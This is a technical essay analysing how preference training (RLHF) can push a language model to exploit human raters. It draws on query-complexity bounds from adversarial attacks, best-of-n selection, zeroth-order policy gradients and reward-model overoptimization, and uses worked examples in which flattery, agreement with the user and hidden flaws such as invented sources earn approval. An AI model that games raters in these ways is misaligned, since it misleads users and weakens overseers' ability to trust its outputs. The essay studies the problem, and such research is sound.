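In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that less consistent raters can differ systematically from more consistent ones. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.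 Either way, averaging would not have recovered the verdicts of the more consistent raters.

Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. When Wu reversed labels at random, reversing 16% halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses in a small reward model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Reversing every label on the close pairs is a harsher test than real raters would pose, because people who guess on a close pair are still right half the time.

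With random errors, some forms of exploitation therefore take many more comparisons than others. Suppose a wording in one answer to one prompt raises approval by 0.05 without improving the answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, establishing this by comparing the answer with and without that wording takes thousands of rater judgments, more than anyone is likely to collect for a single pair.

A bias that most raters share is far easier to detect, because evidence for it accumulates across prompts. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons. If the two responses in every pair differed in some irrelevant feature, and responses with that feature won 51% of the time, the win rate would be about four standard errors above 50%. A reward model could learn the feature even if no comparison were repeated. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency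 to tell users what they want to hear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, summarizing work on the subject, write that training shifts a policy toward agreement if the starting policy's more agreeable answers also tend to receive higher learned rewards.

A hidden flaw requires no search. If raters can't see that an answer skipped a check or invented a source, their comparisons don't train the policy to avoid the flaw, and they train it toward the flaw only if it comes with something raters like. For example, an invented source can make an answer look better supported, and then any comparison that rewards apparent support also rewards the invention.

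## The most that a given number of answers can buy

The query counts so far depend on the search method, the shape of the approval function and how raters err. Counting the ways a search can end gives a cruder limit that applies to every search method.

### Counting the endings

Suppose a search produces an output after two yes-or-no questions, and the second question may depend on the first answer. There are four possible pairs of answers (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no). If the search makes no random choices, each pair leads to one output, so there are at most four possible outputs. With Q questions, there are at most 2^Q.

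Now suppose the searcher wants an output that exploits a rater, but doesn't know what kind of rater will judge it. Let b be the chance that the best blind guess works, meaning the single output that would exploit the largest share of raters if the searcher had to choose without asking anything. Each ending of the search is also a single output, so it works on at most a share b of raters. Even if every ending came up for exactly the raters it works on, all the endings together could cover no more than 2^Q times that share:

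P(success) ≤ 2^Q × b.

To succeed with probability P, the searcher therefore needs at least log₂(P/b) answers, where b is the success rate of the best blind guess. If that guess works on one rater in 1,000, nine answers allow a success rate of at most 512/1,000, or about 51%, and near-certain success takes at least ten. The limit holds even with unlimited computing power. It also holds for randomized searches, because each is a mixture of deterministic searches that obey it.

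If there are 1,000 equally common kinds of rater, each with a different weakness, ten answers can identify a rater's kind, but only if the searcher can always find a comparison that splits the remaining kinds in half. A searcher who can only try one weakness at a time rules out a single kind with each failure and needs about 500 attempts on average. Errors also raise the minimum, from ten answers to about 84 if the rater is right 70% of the time.

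### What an attacker has to find out

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved a limit of this kind for attacks on classifiers. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm. It lacks only the training examples and a record of any random choices the algorithm made. With those, it could rebuild the classifier and would need no queries.

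After q yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every possible input by at most a fixed distance. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best attack with full access would. Głuch and Urbanke define query complexity as the smallest q with which some attacker succeeds on 99% of the classifiers that training might have produced. They proved that

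q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / b),

where κ is the failure rate the attacker accepts, here 1%, and b is the chance that the best fixed rule, chosen without any queries, succeeds on a randomly trained classifier. The proof represents the attack as a tree that branches at every answer and has one rule at the end of each path.

The bound is high when different training samples lead to errors in different places, as happens with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke placed two classes of points on two parallel lines of length m, with about one training example per unit of length on each line. Where one line happens to have a gap between examples, the boundary bulges toward it and creates errors. A blind rule would have to be right about most of the line at once. Because a gap in one place gives no information about gaps farther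 along, the chance of that falls exponentially as m grows. Taking the logarithm shows that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to m to come close to the result of full access.

A classifier that separates the same two lines with one straight boundary should be far easier to attack. Two binary searches find two points on the boundary, which are enough to determine it, so the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

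Głuch and Urbanke's other main case lies between these extremes. The data are points on two spheres with the same center in d dimensions, and the classifier is a small network that squares its internal values, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. In earlier experiments with d = 500, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary inputs, yet moving those inputs by about 0.18 could make it misclassify half of them. The gap between the spheres was 0.3. Głuch and Urbanke proved that finding the network's errors takes at least on the order of d queries in a simplified model of those errors, and conjectured that the real errors are no easier to find. Since roughly d² numbers describe an ellipsoid, they expect about d² queries to be enough. For d = 500, that leaves a range from about 500 to 250,000 queries, ignoring constants.

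A more general result of theirs links security to accuracy. If a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs, and an attacker with full access could make it err on a share η, the attacker needs at least

log₂(η / (3Cδ))

queries. The constant C covers the possibility that some inputs within the attacker's reach are more likely than average to be misclassified. With C = 1, η = 1/2 and δ = 10⁻²⁰, the minimum is 64 queries. An extraordinarily low error rate guarantees only a few dozen queries, because the guarantee grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

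For raters, the unknown training sample corresponds to whatever distinguishes one rater from another, such as expertise, tastes and gaps in knowledge. But a searcher could know in advance what raters have in common. A language model, for example, could have learned it from the enormous amount of human writing it was trained on. If a confident tone sways nine raters in ten, then b is 0.9 and the searcher can succeed nine times in ten without asking anything.

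### Picking the best of many samples

The simplest way to use comparisons is to have the policy write several outputs and keep the one the rater likes best. Choosing among Q + 1 outputs takes Q comparisons, since each comparison eliminates only one candidate, whereas an ideal question would eliminate half of those remaining.

*Measuring Optimization Power* quantifies such a search as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the chance that a random draw would be at least as good as the outcome. An outcome that only one draw in 1,024 would match or beat represents 10 bits. Selecting the best of n samples can supply at most about log₂ n of these selection bits. Each sample is one chance to produce a given kind of output, so n samples can make that kind at most n times as likely.

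| Comparisons Q | Largest increase in the chance of success, any search | Largest increase, picking the best sample | Selection bits from picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11 times | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ times | 101 times | 6.7 |
| 1,023 | 9 × 10³⁰⁷ times | 1,024 times | 10 |

Developers use this procedure, called best-of-n sampling, with a reward model making the choice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied how far it moves a policy from its starting point. Many papers had taken the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original policy to be exactly

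ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in units called nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, the divergence can't exceed one bit however many samples it draws. For n = 1,024, the formula gives 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. That is below the 10 selection bits because the divergence is an average over all the outputs that might win, and only the very best of them become 1,024 times as likely.

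Beirami and colleagues also showed that an output selected from n samples beats a fresh sample from the original policy at most n times in n + 1. The fresh sample is one of n + 1 independent draws, so it has at least a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best or tying for best. The win rate can reach 80% with four samples and 99% with 99, so most of the gain comes from the first few samples.

Selection is limited by what the policy already writes. Suppose one sample in 100 misleads the rater, who always prefers it. The rater's pick from 100 samples is then misleading 63% of the time. If only one sample in a billion misleads the rater, the pick from 1,000 samples is misleading at most one time in a million. A search using ideal questions might find that one-in-a-billion output with 30 answers.

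Training is more powerful than a single round of selection because it changes the policy that produces the next samples. If each round trained the policy to reproduce exactly the best-of-two winners among its current outputs, then after ten rounds its outputs would match the best of 1,024 samples from the original policy. Learning each round's winners that precisely would take many comparisons, but no prompt would need 1,024 samples.

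### A short secret that unlocks a large effect

The counting limit bounds the probability of success but not how much a success achieves. Learning one bit about a system can let someone control more than one additional bit of what it does, as with a password.

A hypothetical device transmits any message of up to a million bits from a user who enters the correct 50-bit password, and otherwise transmits zeros. A user who has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so on average less than a billionth of a bit gets through. A user who knows it can send the full million bits, so learning 50 bits adds almost a million bits of control.

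This is consistent with the counting limit, because fifty exact answers can raise the chance of success by a factor of 2⁵⁰, exactly the increase from a blind guess to certainty. The user could already compose the million-bit message and lacked only a way to send it.

Information does limit some measures of control bit for bit. In the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, from control theory, control is the amount by which a policy reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of a system's state. This reduction can exceed a baseline by at most the number of bits that the policy's actions contain about the system's starting state. But the baseline is the largest reduction that a policy without such information could achieve from any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. It therefore already includes much of what a known password makes possible.

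Like the locked device, a language model can do much more than it currently does. Suppose a small adjustment can switch a policy between writing plain answers and writing flattering ones. A single exact comparison could settle which style raters prefer. If they prefer flattery, the policy might then produce a vast amount of flattering text over a million conversations, though the rater wrote none of it.

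### How little information reinforcement learning receives

Researchers have counted bits in a similar way for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, ends with a reward, often just pass or fail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. A token supplies up to 16 bits early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for a whole episode, which may run to more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or to a million on long tasks. Reinforcement learning on the longest tasks offers about a millionth as much information per unit of computation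 as pretraining, by the essay's estimate.

A pass-or-fail reward provides a full bit on average only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the reward provides only 0.08 bit on average. If the model always fails, the reward provides no information, but a comparison still can, because a rater can prefer one bad answer to another.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the number of bits stays small however large the model is. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, multiply a direction by a number for each episode. The direction is the change to the model's weights that would make the sampled output more likely. It may have billions of components, but it depends only on the policy and the output, so it contains no new information about what earns reward. That information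 enters only through the number, called the advantage, which measures how much better the output scored than others for the same prompt. If the advantage can take B different values, an episode supplies at most log₂ B bits.

In one of the company's experiments, a model was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million episodes, received at most 5.3 million bits from its rewards.

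Preference datasets are smaller still. The 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference contain at most 40,476 bits of answers, or about 5 kilobytes. If raters were right 70% of the time, the answers would carry only about 600 bytes of information about which response was better. A reward model fitted to these comparisons may score millions of outputs, but processing data can't create information about its source. Anything the scores contain about these particular raters' judgments must come from those few kilobytes, though the scores can also reflect what the model learned about people from pretraining.

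Both sources qualify such counts. Thinking Machines notes that the figure of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. A method that also trained the model to predict what it observes during an episode could learn much more from each one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay notes that graded rewards could supply more than one bit, and that bits differ greatly in value. The exact wording of a hasty internet comment contains many bits that nobody needs, while the bit that marks success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task.

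### How much a small update can do

If training receives so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold all of it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. At rank 1, the lowest rank, these are a single column and a single row, which leaves 3 million parameters to train for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Rank-1 training reached the same peak performance on mathematics problems as training all the weights.

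Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the update much further. They fixed a set of random directions in advance, built from the main patterns in the model's own weight matrices, and trained only how far to move along each. Training a single number raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by about 4 percentage points from 76%. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

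The gains extended to harder problems. In a separate run on harder training data, an update of 13 numbers raised the same model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so the 13-number update achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training.

The 26 bytes, or 208 bits, measure the size of the change, and finding it took far more feedback. In the GSM8K run, the model attempted 7,500 problems four times each and went through the set three times, which produced 90,000 rewards. In principle, 208 exact yes-or-no answers could pick out any one of the 2²⁰⁸ possible updates, so the training used hundreds of times as much feedback as an ideal search would need.

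Morris and colleagues suggest that 208 bits can improve a model so much because the model already had the knowledge and training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Their comparisons fit this explanation. Larger models needed smaller updates, presumably because they had more ability to draw on. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so its results could overstate what small updates do in general. The experiments also covered only mathematics, and the results may differ for writing or conversation.

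The feedback must also indicate what matters for the task. Morris and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on worked solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This supplies information with every token, but with 13 trained numbers the model reached 83%, against 91% with rewards. They suggest that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store incidental wording along with the useful method. When the model instead attempts a problem many times and receives rewards, features that help it succeed keep occurring together with reward, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel.

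This largely reconciles the two sides of the debate. Pretraining supplies a lot of information, but only a small part of it concerns any one task. Reinforcement learning supplies very little, but nearly all of it is about what earns reward. That can be enough when the model is already close to the desired behavior, though not to teach a language from scratch. Thinking Machines also points out that a policy that never receives any reward learns nothing.

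The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay reaches a compatible conclusion by different reasoning. It proposes that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but improves other abilities less than pretraining did. This hardly limits exploitation, because winning raters' approval is itself the task. A comparison gives information about approval, as a pass-or-fail reward does about solving a problem.

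Small updates also suggest that a search can have a low effective dimension, since 13 directions were enough here, even though none was chosen with mathematics in mind. If 13 directions in a model's weights could also change how well it pleases raters, the earlier formula for exact labels, 0.52(d − 1), would give about six comparisons for an estimate within 60 degrees of the best direction. This figure is optimistic, because each comparison would be between two slightly different versions of a model, and real raters would find their outputs hard to tell apart. But even several thousand times as many comparisons would fit into an ordinary preference dataset.

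### Which exploits the limit affects

The counting limit matters most when an exploit depends on many separate facts about individual raters. Suppose a company employs 1,000 raters, and each has one of 1,000 equally likely weaknesses. The weaknesses are independent, so learning about one rater doesn't help the searcher with the next, as with the gaps in the nearest-neighbor example. Finding all 1,000 weaknesses takes at least about 10,000 exact answers, or about 84,000 from raters who are right 70% of the time. The larger number is twice the size of HelpSteer3-Preference.

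Actual training would need far more answers than this. The prompts and outputs in a preference dataset are meant to show which answer is better, so most of them would reveal little about a given rater's weakness. A policy without information about who will judge its output also can't use a fact about one rater, even if the data contain it. It can only produce what works best across the whole group, which is again a kind of blind guess.

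A limit on the number of answers hardly affects exploits that work on most raters and that the policy already produces from time to time. If one response in 20 contains flattery, and raters prefer it, making flattery near-certain requires a minimum of only five exact answers. Even plain selection from 100 samples would almost always find it, since the chance that at least one is flattering is 99.4%. Because most raters like flattery, evidence for it also accumulates across prompts.

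Exploits that would work on most people but that the policy never produces fall between these cases. Training has no direct way to reinforce them because raters can reward only what they see. The counting limit is not an obstacle, since a fixed output that sways nearly everyone makes b close to 1. Training can reach such an output if a series of intermediate versions leads to it and each one wins more comparisons than the last.

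## How preference training differs from an attack loop

Whether training produces a policy that wins more comparisons depends on how it turns raters' answers into updates. This calculation closely resembles the one in HopSkipJumpAttack, but it changes a policy's weights instead of an image's pixels. Ordinary training also has several features that an attack lacks, some of which make exploitation easier and others harder.

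### Two estimators side by side

HopSkipJumpAttack, as explained earlier, estimates where to move an image x_t from the labels φ of B altered copies:

(1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b.

A policy gradient can use comparisons in much the same way. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a policy with weights θ writes the output y. The policy writes B outputs, and a rater compares each one with an output from a frozen copy of the policy. If o_b is +1 when the rater prefers the new output y_b and −1 when the rater prefers the other, the estimate is

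(1/B) Σ o_b ∇_θ log π_θ(y_b).

Training therefore makes winning outputs more likely and losing outputs less likely. On average, the estimate equals twice the gradient of the policy's win rate against the frozen copy. Standard RLHF uses a reward model's scores in place of o_b.

The attack is nearly a special case of this formula. Imagine a policy that produces images by adding normally distributed noise of size δ to a central image x_t, so that its weights are simply the pixel values of x_t. The log-probability of an output x = x_t + δu is −‖x − x_t‖² / (2δ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x_t is

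(x − x_t) / δ² = u / δ.

Multiplying this by the label and averaging gives HopSkipJumpAttack's formula, apart from the constant factor 1/δ. HopSkipJumpAttack draws directions of length 1 instead of normal noise, but in many dimensions this changes little except the scale.

| | HopSkipJumpAttack | Policy gradient from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One term of the average | Label times random direction | Preference times gradient of log-probability |
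| Candidates | Copies of one image with added noise | Outputs that the policy writes |
| What the update changes | The pixels of that image | Weights that affect every prompt |
| Where it works | Close to the decision boundary | Wherever the policy's outputs differ in approval |

Two outputs from the same policy are equally likely to win before the rater answers, so preference training doesn't need to search for a boundary. The policy gradient differentiates the policy's probabilities, not the rater's approval, so approval doesn't have to change smoothly from one text to the next.

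### Training a policy without a reward model

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, came even closer to an attack loop. Their algorithm doesn't compute the gradient of the log-probability. It changes the policy's weights at random and asks raters whether the result is better. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and add μv to the weights, where μ is a small step size. This gives a perturbed policy.
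2. Run the current and the perturbed policy to get N pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is everything a policy does from start to finish, such as one complete response.
3. Ask M raters to compare the two trajectories in each pair, and record the fraction who prefer the one from the perturbed policy.
4. Convert each fraction into a difference in value with the inverse of the link function, and average the differences over the N pairs.
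5. Multiply the average by (d/μ)v, where d is the number of weights, and move the weights a short way in the resulting direction.

Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in value is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With d = 100 and μ = 0.1, d/μ is 1,000, so the gradient estimate is about 200v. If one more rater had preferred the perturbed policy's trajectory, the estimate would have been about 240v. The algorithm magnifies every error in the raters' answers by d/μ, so μ can't be too small. It also can't be too large, because comparing the current policy with a distant one gives little information about the slope at the current policy.

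Zhang and Ying proved that after T updates, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run, is at most of the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log M) / √M + Hd√d / √N,

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. The first term falls with the number of updates, the second with the number of raters per pair and the third with the number of pairs per update. Halving the second term takes about four times as many raters. If the number of weights doubles, keeping that term the same takes about 16 times as many.

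The algorithm needs on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, ignoring a logarithmic factor, to bring the squared gradient below ε. Doubling the number of weights, d, multiplies the number of answers by 256. The guarantee covers only reaching a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 25 squares, about half of which had random rewards. An agent took 20 steps, and each step went the opposite way with probability 0.4. The policy had 100 weights, one for each combination of square and move. Each update used a million answers, from 1,000 simulated raters for each of 1,000 pairs. The final policy earned an average of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for training with a reward model and 1.71 for a version of direct preference optimization that kept collecting new comparisons. With a different link function, reducing the number of raters per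 pair from 1,000 to 100 lowered the average only from 2.13 to 2.02.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) then removed the need to know the link function. Its algorithm perturbs the policy's weights along a random direction v, takes a majority vote on whether the perturbed policy is better, and moves the weights along +v if it is and −v if it isn't. This update has almost exactly the same form as the attack's estimator, and Zhang and Ying list the Sign-OPT attack among the closely related methods. For the same accuracy as before, the new bound implies that the number of comparisons grows as d³/ε³. However, each comparison is between two batches of trajectories, and for raters to tell similar policies apart, the batches must grow as d²/ε², to sizes that people would struggle to judge.

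The algorithms did far better in practice than these bounds suggest. In simulations of two running and hopping robots, the policy was a network of about 6,000 weights. Training used 1,000 updates, each based on one pair judged by 101 simulated raters, for a total of 101,000 answers. For d = 6,000, d⁸ is more than 10³⁰. On the hopping task, the 2024 algorithm reached an average return of 3,079 and Sign-SZPO reached 3,055, compared with 1,250 for direct preference optimization with new comparisons. Zhang and Ying attribute the gap between the bounds and these results to the simulators, which have little randomness and regular rewards.

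Two papers extended the method to several agents. In *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (2026), agents share the work of collecting comparisons, and the bound shows a tradeoff in batch size, because larger batches are easier to tell apart but leave fewer comparisons for the same number of trajectories. In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the error from having few raters again grows with the total number of weights and shrinks roughly as 1/√M.

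The most recent result comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They draw a new random direction for every pair, as HopSkipJumpAttack does for every query, because an estimate based on one shared direction does not converge to the true gradient, however many pairs it uses. They also generate both responses in a pair with the same random seed, so the responses are identical until the two policies first choose different words. This removes much of the noise from the comparison.

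Under stronger assumptions, they proved convergence to nearly the best policy that satisfies a set of safety limits. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ answers, where ε is now roughly the remaining shortfall in value. The second term, which grows with d, is the larger one except at extreme accuracy. Ignoring constants, the first term is larger only if ε is below 1/d⁵, which is 1/32,768 even for d = 8.

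Chen, Huang and colleagues also tried the method on a language model with 3 billion weights. They froze the model and trained only eight added numbers, using 512 pairs per update, 256 simulated raters per pair and 300 updates. This required about 39 million comparisons for helpfulness alone, nearly a thousand times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains. The average helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74 while the model stayed within its safety limit. When they optimized the eight numbers only for helpfulness, the score rose quickly, but the safety margin fell to about −0.9, and any margin below zero breaks the limit.

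### Fluent candidates

An attacker who adds random noise to an image tries every direction equally. A language model instead writes fluent answers that differ in ways people notice, such as length, tone, structure and claims. Random changes to the letters of an answer would mostly produce typos, and raters would learn nothing useful from comparing them.

The noise in the policy-gradient estimate comes from differences among the outputs the policy generates. If the gradients of their log-probabilities nearly all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the search has an effective dimension close to k, and a comparison is about as useful as it would be in a space of k dimensions, even if the policy has billions of weights.

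Suppose k = 20 and the approval of a new output typically differs from that of the reference by 1. By the earlier calculation for noisy gradient estimates, Bradley-Terry raters would need to make about 1.95(k − 1), or 37, comparisons for the estimate to have a cosine of 0.5 with the best direction. If the new outputs were slight alterations whose approval typically differed by only 0.2, the same estimate would take more than 600. Fluent samples therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed, both by reducing the number of directions and by making the options easier to tell apart. The value of k is an assumption, but a small k would fit with the large effects of very small updates in the experiments on mathematics problems.

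A language model has learned from its training text how people write when they want to persuade, reassure or impress. This makes it easier to exploit raters with behavior that the model already shows. In an attack, prior knowledge of smooth image patterns plays a similar role, but the attacker has to supply it.

For behavior that the policy hardly ever shows, the effect is the opposite. Consider a policy with a single weight that sets the probability p of ending an answer with a compliment. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for an answer with the compliment and −p for one without. If the compliment wins 70% of comparisons with a plain answer and two plain answers are equally likely to win, the average update is

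0.4 p(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 this is 0.019. For a compliment that appears once in a million answers it is 0.0000004, and for one that never appears it is zero. An attacker could write the compliment into an answer and test it, but training can't test it until the policy produces it. The Kullback-Leibler penalty strengthens this protection by penalizing the policy for raising the probability of outputs that were very unlikely under the starting policy.

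### One update for all prompts

A hard-label attack usually works on one image at a time, so the attacker can use whatever works on that image and start again with the next. Preference training updates a policy's weights, which changes its answers to every prompt, including prompts that no rater saw.

Suppose 1,000 raters each make one comparison, all on different prompts, and in every pair one answer is more flattering. If each rater has a 55% chance of preferring the flattering answer, those answers win about 550 comparisons and lose 450. The updates add up to a net push of about 100 toward flattery, while the random scatter is about √1,000, or 32. Now suppose half the raters strongly prefer bullet points and the other half dislike them just as strongly. Their pushes cancel on average, leaving only the scatter. A weakness unique to one rater affects only one of the 1,000 comparisons.

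Training thus strengthens tricks that work on most raters and prompts, including those that exploit shared biases, which a majority vote can't remove, while tricks that work on only one person average out. Once the model has learned to exploit a common weakness, it can do so in every conversation without further comparisons.

A single rule can also adapt to the person. "Agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed" leads to opposite answers for two users who disagree, but evidence for the rule accumulates across both. The policy can infer which opinion to support from the prompt. Raters appear to reward this rule. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues, in which responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred.

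### Quality and flattery in the same comparisons

An attacker wants only a wrong label. Preference training also rewards answers that are actually better, because raters prefer them, so part of the optimization improves the answers.

Suppose that a policy's outputs differ in quality q and flattery s, which vary independently and normally, each with a standard deviation of 1. Raters' approval is

f = q + 0.5s,

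and they choose between randomly drawn outputs according to the Bradley-Terry model. They then pick the output with the higher approval only about 74% of the time. Developers fit a reward model with one weight for each feature. After 300 comparisons, the estimated weight on quality is 1.0 with a standard error of about 0.13, and the weight on flattery is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.11. A few hundred unreliable answers are enough to establish that flattery pays, with an estimate more than four standard errors above zero.

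The optimal policy under the Kullback-Leibler penalty multiplies the probability of each output by exp(f/τ), up to a constant, where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the features are normally distributed, this changes only their averages. For τ = 0.5, average quality rises by 1/0.5 = 2 and average flattery by 0.5/0.5 = 1. Approval therefore rises by 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Flattery accounts for 0.5 of that, so one fifth of the gain is exploitation.

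Aiming only at flattery would exploit raters more. The policy in the example moved 2.5 nats from its starting point and raised flattery by 1. Moving the same distance by changing only flattery would have raised it by √5, or about 2.24. The policy's increase is less than half as large because quality also affects the comparisons.

This protection depends on how much the policy's answers vary in quality. Suppose the task is so hard that the standard deviation of quality is only 0.25, while flattery varies as before. The average of each feature moves by its weight times its variance, divided by τ. Quality now rises by only 1 × 0.0625/0.5 = 0.125, while flattery still rises by 1. Approval rises by 0.625, and four fifths of that (0.5) comes from flattery. The split is the same if quality varies as much as before but is so hard to judge that its weight in raters' approval falls from 1 to 0.25.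 Exploitation should therefore account for a larger share of the gains in approval on tasks at the limit of what the policy can do or the raters can check.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that it is often unclear whether sycophancy grows because of the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or the interaction between them. In this example, both the reward and the optimization are needed. The comparisons set the reward's weight on flattery at 0.5, and the strength of the optimization determines how much flattery that weight produces.

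### Reusing each comparison

In Zhang and Ying's algorithms, each batch of answers supports one update, whereas a reward model reuses the same answers for as long as training continues. Once developers have fitted the two weights in the example, they can halve the penalty to τ = 0.25 and raise average flattery by 2 instead of 1 without asking raters more questions. The number of comparisons limits how well training can identify what raters like, but not how far the policy then goes in that direction.

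An attacker with a substitute network has the same advantage, since querying the substitute takes few resources, but the attacker must eventually test the result on the real target. Developers who collect all their comparisons before training the policy never make the equivalent check against human judgment.

Heavy optimization against a reward model also exploits errors that raters don't share. Suppose the outputs in the example also vary in 20 features that raters ignore, such as the number of commas, each independently and with a standard deviation of 1. Their true weights are zero, but after 300 comparisons each estimated weight will typically be off by about 0.10 in one direction or the other. The policy moves along all 20. The reward model credits this with a gain of about

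20 × 0.0097 / 0.5 = 0.39,

where 0.0097 is the average squared error of a weight. Raters would notice no improvement at all.

Zhang and Ying saw a severe case in their robot simulations. One standard method they tested fit a reward model to part of its data, then trained the policy on that model's scores. The learned reward kept rising while the true return fell below that of the starting policy. On the hopping task, the method's final return was 195, compared with more than 3,000 for the two algorithms that worked directly from new comparisons. The simulated raters chose based on the true return and had no biases, so the policy exploited only the reward model.

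With a reward model, exploiting raters therefore takes fewer comparisons, but the model adds mistakes of its own. These mistakes can divert the search. For example, if a policy earns a high score by using commas, training pushes it less toward what would actually win raters over.

### Whether more feedback would correct it

According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, corrective feedback from people can reduce exploitation of the reward model if that model keeps learning during training. The essay adds that this could fail if the policy finds new exploits faster than people can correct them, or if it learns to trick people.

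The opposing view is that a reward model's fragility affects only sample efficiency, meaning how many comparisons training needs for a good result. Suppose the reward model overrates commas, and the policy starts filling its outputs with them. Raters prefer other answers, and the updated reward model stops rewarding commas. The policy may then exploit another error, which the raters also correct. On this view, the reward model only has to be roughly right about the outputs the current policy writes, not about every possible text. A policy that keeps switching between silly exploits is useless but not very dangerous, and developers would notice the problem early and have a commercial reason to fix it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the number of comparisons needed should fall over time.

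Both sides can accept this description and still disagree about how many comparisons are needed. If correcting one exploit also teaches the reward model about many similar ones, the number may grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task. If nearly every exploit needs its own correction, the number could grow exponentially. Experience with classifiers gives some reason to worry, because adversarial training applies the same kind of correction deliberately and on a large scale, and it has made them harder to fool without making them secure. Collecting new comparisons is also slow and expensive, so developers have an incentive to collect as few as possible. On the other hand, RLHF has worked well enough for widely used products, and its policies don't need to withstand every possible attack.

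Another disagreement is whether rewarding an exploit before it is corrected could establish a tendency that later training teaches the policy to hide instead of removing. A skeptic can answer that brief rewards for a changing series of unrelated errors are unlikely to teach anything so general. Developers could avoid the question by training the policy against the current reward model, collecting comparisons of the results, updating the reward model, and then restarting from the earlier policy. No version they keep would then have earned reward from the exploit. This would take more comparisons than ordinary training, and the number of extra comparisons would show how much additional human judgment the reward model's fragility requires.

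Leaving out the reward model doesn't resolve the dispute, because a policy trained with direct preference optimization can also fit accidental patterns in a small set of comparisons.

The argument for correction holds only if raters prefer the better answer once they see the exploit. The example with two real features and 20 meaningless ones shows what happens when they don't. The table gives the gain from each kind of feature as the number of comparisons grows, with τ = 0.5.

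| Comparisons | False gain from 20 meaningless features | Gain in approval from flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

More comparisons nearly eliminate the reward model's own errors. The gain from flattery stays the same because raters do prefer flattering answers, and the reward model correctly predicts this.

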